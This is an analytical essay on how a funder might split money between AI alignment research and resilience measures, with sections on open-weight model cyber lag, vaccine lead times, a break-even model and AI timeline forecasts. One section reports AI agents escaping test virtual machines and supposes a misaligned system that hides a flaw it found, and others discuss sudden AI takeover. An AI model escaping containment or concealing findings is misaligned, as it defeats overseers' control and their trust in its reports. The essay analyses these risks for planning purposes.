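Restricting access is the other fast measure. While the owners of vulnerable sites were patching, London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and others took their websites offline, which removes the danger immediately but also the service. AI developers can also restrict access to a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. A philanthropist can't buy such a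 delay directly, but can pay for the tests that show when one is needed.

### Vaccines and emergency production

Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public on 11 January 2020, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Design took less than 1 per cent of the 326 days between the genome's release and that authorisation, and nearly all the rest went on trials and manufacture. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The US government saved more time by paying companies to make doses before the trials had finished, accepting that some might be useless.

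The 100 Days Mission aims to remove most of the time that vaccine development still takes. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, proposed it in 2021, and the G7 governments backed it. The plan is to prepare as much as possible beforehand, including prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, trial sites with agreed procedures, and factories that can switch products. The 100 days are a target, and a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus might take longer.

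During the COVID-19 pandemic, General Motors delivered ventilators on schedule, but by then doctors had learned to treat many patients without them, and a large number went into storage. A funder who waits until an emergency has begun still has to guess what people will need five months later.

### What takes years

Most general defences take a long time to put in place. A factory needs construction, equipment and a licence. Electrical transformers come from a few manufacturers with full order books. The cheapest time to improve a building's ventilation is when the owner is replacing the system anyway, so protecting a city at the lowest cost means waiting for thousands of separate renovations. Food reserves can grow each year only by the amount that harvests exceed what people eat.

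Masks can have a long lead time in a pandemic, even though a machine makes one in seconds. In the spring of 2020, hospitals around the world wanted them at once, prices rose several times over, and many orders never arrived. Lead times also grow for anything else that many buyers need at the same time, including the services of security engineers, so a funder should not judge them by how fast a supplier delivers now.

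Upgrading software can be as slow as renovating buildings, because releasing a patch isn't enough when millions of owners have to be persuaded and paid to upgrade. The most common version of PHP that Censys found was 7.4.33, with 6.7 million services, and PHP's developers stopped updating the 7.4 line about four years ago.

### Paying early to respond faster

Readiness spending is a small early payment that shortens the lead time later. It may keep an idle factory staffed, settle the terms of a contract before anyone needs it, or keep trained people on call. The funder can then hold the rest of the money until there is an alarm.

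The Holly Springs vaccine plant is an example of a government paying for capacity before an emergency. In January 2009 the US health department agreed to pay the drug company Novartis 487 million dollars towards the plant, which was meant to make 150 million doses within six months of a declared flu pandemic. A government that ordered such a plant on the day of the declaration would wait about five years for the licence before that six months could begin. The department agreed to pay about 3.25 dollars for each dose of emergency capacity, and Novartis paid a large part of the building cost itself.

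The alternative is to rent capacity. In 2023 the European Commission signed contracts paying vaccine makers about 160 million euros a year to keep factories ready to supply around 325 million doses a year in an emergency, roughly the same rate as Holly Springs. Leaving aside inflation and the exchange rate, three years of these payments equal the American government's share of the plant. Building therefore looks cheaper if the danger is ten years away, but if the danger is three years away, a new plant would open too late and renting is the only option. A funder who expects the danger soon should favour standing contracts even at a high yearly price, and accept that the money buys nothing if the emergency never comes.

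Idle capacity can also fail when someone uses it. The US government had paid Emergent BioSolutions since 2012 to keep a Baltimore plant ready for emergencies. In early 2021 workers there mixed up the ingredients of two Covid-19 vaccines and spoiled up to 15 million doses. Without regular practice runs, a plant under a readiness contract may take longer to deliver than the government expects.

A private funder could hardly afford a vaccine plant, but could fund the equivalent for software. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The team had known of the underlying problem for two years and had debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. Ten more full-time engineers, at an assumed 200,000 dollars each,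 would cost 2 million dollars a year, or 2 per cent of the 100 million dollar fund. They could have fixed the flaw before anyone needed an emergency patch. However, the PHP team also blamed its own management, so extra staff might not have been enough.

### Four months to prepare for misuse

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and run. The most capable models have so far been closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer's service, where the developer can watch for misuse and ban users. If a dangerous ability appears in a closed model some months before it appears in an open one, people with access to the closed model can use those months to fix the weaknesses it could be used to exploit. The fixes need to be in place before the open model is released, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and users can remove its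 safeguards.

Estimates of the lag differ with what researchers measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, judged by an index of general ability. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, with earlier closed models:

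- On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as closed models from four months before.
- On a simulated break-in to a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before.

AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. In AISI's internal tests, open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

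The lag may have stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on cyber ability in October 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reports that when the two governments' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. Four months is still a sensible figure to plan with, because a defender loses more by overestimating the time available than by underestimating it.

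Defenders can use the lag only once they have access. Mozilla got early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and Mozilla's improved methods of steering them and filtering their output. So even a defender with early access had to learn how to use the models well.

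PHP did not benefit from the four-month lag between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April and the end of August, when Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.3's weights. The flaws had been in PHP's code since at least 2012, but Calif and another company, Wiz, found them only in August. The fix came more than seven weeks after the weights were due, so a strong open model was available for weeks while the flaws were unfixed. Amazon's decoy servers recorded the first attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the fix. If a foundation takes two months to approve a grant, half of a four-month lag is over before the engineers start, which is an argument for paying them in advance.

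So far the damage has been smaller than many people feared. ITPro reports millions of attempted attacks through the PHP flaws but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because a real attack is harder than a demonstration. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released openly in April, since GLM-5.3 had reached the same level without disaster. After a month of serious disclosures he still largely stood by this, but he doubted that "fine" was the right word, because he expected an expensive upheaval in how companies maintain software.

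His comparison assumes that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos. By Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means models from the start of 2026, before Mythos existed. If Epoch AI is right, attackers have not yet had an open model as strong as Mythos, and the quiet of 2026 is weak evidence of what will happen when they do. Attackers will also pay less to use an open model. AISI found that one long simulated attack cost about 85 dollars with a closed model and an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2.

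None of this carries over easily to biology. AISI warns that its results cover only hacking ability. The timing also differs, because the lag begins when a closed model gains an ability, while work on a vaccine can begin only when someone has sequenced the virus. In four months a funder could help DNA suppliers improve their screening, which takes software and agreement among firms, but could not bring a vaccine plant any closer.

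### When the danger is the leading system

The lag protects people because defenders have a stronger model than attackers and can use it to find flaws first. If the most capable system is itself the attacker, defenders have no stronger model to use, and the lag is zero.

A new generation of AI models can find serious flaws that earlier ones missed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox after several earlier models had helped to harden it. It also reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual machines, the usual way to contain an AI system during testing, and ran code on the host computers. A misaligned system as capable as GPT-6 Cyber would have faced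 defences that only earlier models had checked.

In this case OpenAI used what it learned to patch its own software and tighten its networks, including the infrastructure it uses to train models. A developer can use the leading system to find flaws in its own defences, but has to trust the results. If the system is misaligned, it might report 80 flaws and hide one more. People could check its work with older, weaker models that they trust more, but those models missed the flaws in the first place. Resilience against the leading system therefore depends partly on alignment research, unlike resilience against a criminal with a downloaded model.

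Some measures would still help in a sudden takeover if they were in place beforehand. Power stations and waterworks that staff can run by hand stay useful when an AI system controls the computers. Backups on disconnected disks let a company rebuild its records. Stores of food and masks weaken threats to cut off supplies or release a disease. Such measures might slow a takeover attempt, or let people recover from one that only partly succeeds.

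Suppose, as an invented example, that nine in ten attempts at a sudden takeover would succeed today and that good physical defences would lower this to eight in ten. The risk from such takeovers would then fall by about 11 per cent. Nobody has measured either success rate, but if the gain is this small, a funder who fears sudden takeover most would put most of the money into alignment. A funder who mainly fears criminals and hostile states would find more worth funding in resilience.

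### Food, electricity and AGI safety

A few researchers have tried to compare resilience with AGI safety dollar for dollar. One is David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers preparation for a collapse of industry. *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*, from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, where Denkenberger then worked, lists the possible causes as an extreme solar storm, a large cyber attack, or a pandemic that frightens essential workers into staying at home.

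The researchers use Monte Carlo simulation. For each uncertain input, such as the chance of a catastrophe, the lasting harm it would do and how far preparation would reduce that harm, they choose a range instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the long-term good per dollar for preparation and for AGI safety, and repeats this many times. The result is the share of draws in which preparation does more good per dollar, so a confidence of 88 per cent depends on the chosen ranges and is not an observed frequency.

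The 2021 paper has two models, both of which compare preparation with AGI safety research after the world has already committed 3 billion dollars to that research. One model, with inputs partly from a poll at an effective altruism conference, gives 88 per cent confidence that preparation does more good per dollar, averaged over the first 30 million dollars or so. The other gives 50 per cent, averaged over about 50 million. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) then applied the method to food in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, are those that people could produce with little or no sunlight after a nuclear war or some other disaster had darkened the sky. Using inputs partly from a survey of global catastrophe researchers, the paper gives about 84 per cent confidence that the 100 millionth dollar spent on these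 foods does more good than a dollar spent on AGI safety, and 98 per cent confidence for the first money spent.

They advised spending most of the money for resilient foods within a few years, because a catastrophe that ruins harvests could happen in any year and specialists in food and farming could start work at once if funded. This kind of danger favors spending early over holding money. A nuclear war may give no useful warning, and a funder would learn most of what there is to know about resilient foods such as mushrooms sooner by making an early grant than by waiting.

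Much of the result comes from how few people work on resilience. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule, if two problems are equally grave and equally hard, an extra dollar does 100 times as much where $30 million has already been spent as where $3 billion has. So work on a danger much smaller than AI can be the better use of that dollar. In a draft on the EA Forum, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues still wrote that AGI safety was more important and should get more money in total. When they tested their two models, AGI safety came out ahead only after they set four inputs to their pessimistic ends at once in one model, and seven in the other.

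Such tests vary the model's inputs but not its structure, which is also open to doubt. Estimates of the long-term value of both causes depend on guesses about whether civilisation would recover from a collapse, and history offers little evidence about that. A collapse of industry would also stop the manufacture of advanced chips, and someone who thinks AI is the greater danger might count the resulting delay in AI development as a partial benefit. ALLFED stood to gain from the conclusion, which is a reason to want inputs from other people, though not proof of error. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published Alex Bates's evaluation of the foods paper (2023), and Denkenberger and colleagues replied the same year.

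Another problem is that the researchers chose their inputs before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and forecasts of AGI within a few years are much more common now. If AGI arrives earlier, safety research done today is worth more, but food preparations matter for less time, assuming AGI either ends in disaster or makes them unnecessary. Suppose that preparations made in 2026 would protect people until 2038, Ord's median year for transformative AI. Waiting three years loses three of those twelve years, or a quarter of the benefit. If AGI arrives in 2031, the same wait loses three years out of five. Short timelines therefore reduce the total benefit of food preparations but increase the share lost by waiting.

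A funder concerned only with AI would also have to exclude the benefit of protection against solar storms and other disasters unrelated to AI. How much benefit remains depends on whether AI makes the other disasters more likely. Help Net Security quotes an executive at the industrial security firm Dragos describing a test on a mock power plant, in which a leading AI model with almost no instructions found two unknown flaws in engineering software and exposed the settings that decide when circuit breakers open. A laboratory test is far from a national blackout, but it makes loss of electricity a plausible form of AI catastrophe. The 2021 models treated AI catastrophe and loss of electricity as separate causes competing for the same money.

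## How much held money must grow to be worth holding

A funder can wait to fund the fastest resilience measures until a threat is clear, but then gives up whatever the money could have done for alignment research in 2026. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the money grows in the meantime. A small illustrative model, made for this reference, gives a rough answer. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to show how the answer changes, not estimates.

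### The model

The funder has one dollar, which is small next to what the rest of the field spends. Spending it on alignment research now does good only if the research is ready before AI becomes dangerous. Let p be the probability of that. In the model, p is 0.7 for a research lead time of three years, roughly between the figures that Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts imply.

If the funder holds the dollar, it grows to R dollars, which go to a fast resilience measure once there is a warning. They do good if the warning period is longer than the measure's lead time, which has probability q, and if the danger is one that resilience can reduce. The share of such dangers is s. In every other respect, the model assumes that a dollar achieves the same whichever way the funder spends it. The early dollar is then worth p and the held one R × q × s, and they are equal when

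R = p / (q × s).

The break-even multiple is how many times over held money must grow to do as much good as the same money spent now. If q = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the warning comes in time in five of ten possible futures, and resilience helps in two of those five. Early research is ready in seven of the ten. Because a held dollar is useful in two futures rather than seven, it must grow to 3.5 dollars to match a dollar spent now.

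| Case | q | s | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Gradual takeoff | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 1 |
| Sudden takeover | 0.1 | 0.1 | 70 |

In the gradual case, the required growth multiple is slightly below 1, so money held without earning a return would do about as well as money spent on early research. In the sudden case, there is rarely time to spend held money, and spending it rarely helps even when there is time.

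The research lead time matters much less than q and s. The multiple in the middling case would be 2.5 if p were 0.5 and 4.5 if p were 0.9.

### When the funder doesn't know which case is true

For someone who thinks a gradual takeoff and a sudden takeover are equally likely, held money has to grow about 1.9-fold to break even. The held dollar is useful 72 per cent of the time in the gradual case and 1 per cent of the time in the sudden one. The average is 36.5 per cent, and the break-even multiple is 0.7/0.365, or about 1.9. Averaging the two cases' multiples would wrongly give about 35. In a footnote to his 2015 models, Cotton-Barratt warns against averaging ratios of this kind, because the relevant figure is the ratio of the expected values.

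Even a 10 per cent chance of a gradual takeoff lowers the multiple from 70 to about 8.6. The figure of 70 therefore applies only if a funder is very confident of a sudden takeover.

### Each measure has its own q

Since q depends on a lead time, it differs from one resilience measure to the next. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a warning period, if there is one at all, would last half a year, with a 90 per cent interval from one month to two years. Suppose that the logarithm of its length follows a bell curve with that interval. With s still at 0.4, the multiples are:

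| Lead time of the measure | q | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.99 | 1.8 |
| 100 days | 0.66 | 2.7 |
| 5 months | 0.49 | 3.6 |
| 326 days | 0.21 | about 8 |
| 2 years | 0.05 | 35 |

The middling case thus describes something like General Motors' ventilators. If a donor waited for the warning and then paid for a vaccine that took as long as the first one against Covid-19, the held money would need to grow more than twice as much. A large power transformer is a poor use for held money on almost any assumption about returns.

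### What investments would have to earn

At Cook and Corlouer's long-run return of 8.5 per cent a year, one dollar grows to 1.28 dollars over three years. They think the rate could be higher if AI speeds up economic growth, or lower because the figure comes from an American share index that happened to do well. Their 90 per cent interval of 3 to 15 per cent a year would multiply the money by between 1.09 and 1.52 over three years. Even the top of that range is far below 3.5, which would take about 52 per cent a year for three years, or about 15 years at 8.5 per cent.

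At ordinary returns, holding money is worthwhile only if q × s is at least 0.55. Neither q nor s can exceed 1, so if either is below 0.55, holding is not worthwhile however high the other is. Only a funder who expects both a long warning and a danger that resilience can handle should hold ordinary shares for this purpose.

At 100 per cent a year, the dollar becomes 8 dollars in three years, and holding is better by a wide margin in the middling case. Some AI companies have grown faster than that. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Just Raised $30 Billion at a $380 Billion Valuation* reports that Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in five months. However, a valuation also rises when new investors put money in, so existing shareholders gain less. The sudden case needs about 312 per cent a year, which is covered only by the top of the range of 10 to 100 times that MacAskill and Davidson think plausible.

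These comparisons assume that the funder can spend everything once the warning comes. Cook and Corlouer assumed that funders would manage to spend only 10 per cent in half a year, with an interval from 1 to 50 per cent. Funders might doubt that the alarm was real, own assets that they could not sell quickly, or face slow transactions. The middle multiple rises from 3.5 to 7 if only half of the held money goes out in time, and to 35 if only a tenth does. A funder holding money for an emergency therefore gains a good deal by keeping it in assets that can be sold within days.

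### When other people's money grows too

So far the field has stood still while the funder waits. Now let total yearly spending grow G-fold over the same period, and apply the 1/x rule with x as the amount everyone spends that year. A late dollar joins a sum G times larger and does 1/G as much good, so the requirement becomes

R = G × p / (q × s).

| Case | G = 1 | G = 2 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
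| Middling | 3.5 | 7 | 35 |
| Gradual takeoff | about 1 | 1.9 | 9.7 |
| Sudden takeover | 70 | 140 | 700 |

An eightfold return exceeds the middling requirement only if G is below about 2.3, and if G is 10, it falls short even in a gradual takeoff. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, from which much AI safety money has come, at 10 to 25 per cent a year, which would make G between 1.3 and 2 over three years. In *About me and Manifund*, Manifund's founder says spending on frontier AI has been growing two- to fivefold a year and expects spending on safety to grow faster. Even if safety spending only doubles each year, G will be 8 over three years, which cancels a return of 100 per cent a year.

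The full penalty applies only if returns diminish separately within each year. This happens when each year has a limited number of good projects and able people, and money held past that year can no longer fund them. In Cotton-Barratt's original rule, x covers all the years before people need the solution, so G has no effect on the choice between an early and a late dollar for the same problem. For the choice between alignment now and resilience later, his rule compares the total funding each problem will have received. If alignment research will have received 3 billion dollars by the time it is needed and resilience 300 million, the held dollar does ten times as much good as the simple model assumes, and the middling multiple falls to 0.35.

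Returns may also diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies. In Cook and Corlouer's model, returns diminish within each year, but the value of an extra research dollar is proportional to 1/x^0.7, where x is that year's spending. Tenfold growth in spending then makes a late dollar about five times less valuable, and the middling multiple is 17.5 instead of 35.

### Holding the money for AI labour

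The held dollar could also go to alignment research that AI systems carry out during the warning period. This changes s most. The model assumes that alignment research, early or late, works against whatever danger arrives, so s becomes 1 and the multiple is p/q. The multiple falls from 3.5 to 1.4 in the middling case, to about 0.8 in the gradual case, and from 70 to 7 in the sudden case.

It changes q only if AI researchers finish sooner or later than a resilience measure would be ready. They may finish sooner, because a funder can add more of them without recruiting. But experiments on large models take time to run however many AI researchers there are, and the warning has to come early enough for the experiments to finish and for developers to apply the results.

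The multiple for AI labour also depends on u, the probability that the AI systems are both able to do the research and trustworthy enough for people to use the results. It is p/(q × u), or 2.8 in the middling case when u = 0.5. With equal warning, AI labour is a better use of held money than resilience whenever u is greater than s. In a sudden takeover by a misaligned system, u is probably very low, so the fall from 70 to 7 is too optimistic.

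A funder who holds money doesn't have to choose between resilience and AI labour in advance. Suppose the funder can tell which danger has arrived, buys resilience where it helps (40 per cent of the time), and otherwise buys AI labour, with u at 0.5. The held dollar is then useful with probability 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35, and must grow by a multiple of 2 to be worth holding. Some of the advantage of waiting comes from keeping this choice open.

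### What the model leaves out

The model favours alignment research by assuming it helps against every danger, even misuse by criminals. If early research helps against only 60 per cent of dangers, the middle estimate is that held money must grow by a factor of 2.1 to be worth holding.

It also treats a late dollar as no better or worse than an early one, apart from timing. Cook and Corlouer list reasons why a late dollar might be worth less or more. During an alarm, people may panic, and those who believe AGI is close may care less about money. But everyone would have a clearer idea of what AGI looks like, and people would work harder and listen more readily.

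The model compares single dollars, so the best choice under it is always to put everything on one side. That suits a small donor, but if one funder supplied nearly all the money, diminishing returns would favour a mixture. Under the 1/x rule, R again drops out and the best early share is p/(p + q × s), which is 78 per cent in the middling case, 49 per cent in the gradual one and 99 per cent in the sudden one. The funder with 100 million dollars is closer to the small donor, except in a narrow field where 20 million would be most of the budget. Cotton-Barratt recommends separate efforts for early and late AI over a single strategy meant to handle both.

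If three years of new evidence make later grants twice as good, the growth that held money needs in the middling case halves to 1.75 times. But Manifund points out that funders also learn from making early grants. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives another reason to prepare for early AI first. People who do so have time to change plans if AI turns out to be slow, while those who prepare only for slow AI cannot catch up if it comes fast. Delaney makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years and cannot be rushed at the end.

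A funder could spend 10 cents of the dollar now on readiness, meaning contracts and staff that shorten the lead time. If this raises q from 0.5 to 0.7, the multiple needed on the whole dollar falls to 2.8. The spending is worthwhile if it raises q by more than a ninth, here to above about 0.56. Manifund thinks readiness spending is hard to separate from ordinary grants, because an ordinary grant to a young organisation also gives it the years it needs to find out what to do and earn trust.

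**Early AI and high returns.** R and q are not independent, because AI shares should do best if AI comes soon. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI comes within three years. In that case AI shares grow eightfold but q is only 0.3. Otherwise they grow 1.28 times and q is 0.6. Multiplying the average R of 3.3 by the average q of 0.51 and an s of 0.4 gives the held dollar a value of 0.67, almost as good as early research at 0.7. The correct figure is

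0.4 × (0.3 × 8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.28 × 0.6) ≈ 0.50.

The average return looks high because of futures in which there is little time to spend the money.

The same link also helps donors, because the shares pay most in scenarios where early research isn't ready. Investors call holding assets that do well when money is most needed, such as oil shares for a donor who worries about climate change, mission-correlated investing. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* puts the right amount at 5 to 20 per cent of an altruistic portfolio, adjusted for risk, but finds that donors in effective altruism would at first gain more by improving their returns for the risk they already take. Mowshowitz, quoted under a copy of Manifund's reply, objects that buying AI shares, if anything, speeds up the danger.

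### The quantities in dispute

MacAskill and Davidson disagree with Cook and Corlouer mainly about R, which the first pair put at 10 to 100 times and the second at about 1.3 times over three years. Manifund accepts that R could be large but expects G to be larger, because future donors already own AI shares. Mowshowitz would dispute the assumption that a dollar spent late achieves as much as one spent early.

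Someone who mainly fears a sudden takeover gives both q and s low values, while someone who fears misuse or slowly accumulating harm gives both higher ones. The forum commenter who wants pilot factories before AGI would presumably set q low for those measures. Ord and Kokotajlo disagree about p, which affects the multiple less than the other variables do. For AI labour, the disagreement is about u. MacAskill suggested a foundation run by AI, and Manifund replied that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over.

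## How long there is, and how much warning

The break-even model used round numbers for the chance that early research is ready in time and the chance that a warning lasts long enough for a funder to act on it. Research with a three-year lead time that starts in December 2026 will be ready in time if dangerous AI arrives after the end of 2029.

### Forecasts that moved within a year

The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

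In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times and guessed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He took 20 times as the level that marks an automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months,

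and so ends in mid-2028. Two other methods, one based on the revenue of AI companies and one on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates, and the group took this as mildly encouraging. Brendan Halstead thought the model too confident and lowered its figures to a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

Less than three months later, the group replaced these dates with much earlier ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a very similar milestone by January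 2029 at 28 per cent.

Larger groups of forecasters expect AGI later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published on 2 June 2026, AGI meant AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 2047. On 26 July, Metaculus's question list showed October 2032 for the first general AI system, and August 2028 for a looser milestone, "weakly general" AI.

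| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast | Chance it comes after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April | automated coder | median mid-2028 | under 50% |
| Lifland | April | automated coder | median mid-2030 | a little over 50% |
| Halstead | August | automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | 40% |
| AI Futures Project | November | AI that automates all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | under 35% to under 65%, depending on the author |
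| Metaculus | July | first general AI system | median October 2032 | over 50% |
| Ord | March | transformative AI | median 2038, 10% within three years | about 87% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | June | AGI, strictly defined | median 2050, if before 2100 | over 60%, probably far over |

Only Halstead's and Ord's figures give a fairly precise probability, and Ord's need a little interpolation between his 10 per cent for three years and 20 per cent for five. A median shows only whether the chance by a given date is above or below one half. For the expert panel, multiplying 80 per cent by one half gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The chance by 2029 must be lower, but the median does not show how much lower.

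The milestones also differ. An automated coder would probably come before transformative AI, so Halstead's 40 per cent is too low for transformative AI on his own views. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A funder who expects governments or companies to slow it down should raise the figures in the last column.

A funder who doesn't know which forecast to believe can average 25 per cent for the AI Futures Project in November, 70 per cent for Metaculus and 87 per cent for Ord, which gives 61 per cent. The first two numbers are guesses that fit the published forecasts. The average is close to the 70 per cent in the break-even model. A funder who fully accepts the November forecast would use 25 per cent instead. In the middling case, money held for later would then need to grow only 1.25 times rather than 3.5 times, but there would be much less time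 to grow it.

### Is AI already speeding itself up?

How fast takeoff will be depends largely on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers find the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10 per cent improvement leads to another 5 per cent, which leads to another 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain levels off at 20 per cent. If each improvement instead leads to a slightly larger one, as an intelligence explosion requires, progress keeps accelerating until chips, experiments or ideas run short.

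In September 2026 the evidence still favoured the first. Cunningham and others judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, and Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. A paper that month by more than 20 researchers took the possibility of an explosion seriously. In some of the paper's extrapolations, which the researchers called tentative, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame.

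On 5 November, METR published the findings of its eleven-week examination of Anthropic from the inside. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

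METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Three months earlier, a boost that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance in even their most aggressive forecast.

The estimate is shakier than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them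 by saying that details of what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Some of the supporting evidence is even weaker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. If the whole company were really 12 times as productive, a doubling of progress would be surprisingly small. METR had stronger grounds for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also saw no significant bottleneck ahead, though outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

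Other data suggest slower progress. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they consist of tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He looks at how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's task measurements implied. The two findings can both be true, because METR's estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks. They also come from different companies, and Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has published nothing comparable.

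The disagreement matters because messy work may be the last thing limiting the feedback loop. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord says the outcome largely depends on whether AI progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which current models may be able to make, or needs rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the trend in several ways and got dates for a superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, so the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement between three methods had also reassured the group in August. Their model gave later dates when they required it to match a boost of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, because those two figures imply a slower build-up than the model usually produces.

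Recent errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress, though. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicted in mid-January how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year, and by early March thought the prediction was clearly too cautious. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A funder should therefore give the short forecasts more weight than in the spring, without treating 2027 as settled.

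### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord wrote *Broad Timelines* eight months before METR's findings, but his main advice doesn't depend on any one median. He argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to spread one's own probabilities widely. Many of the experts already do. In March, Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance to the following year and another 10 per cent to dates more than 25 years away. In estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every forecaster had at least fifty years between the date with a 10 per cent chance and the date with a 90 per cent chance.

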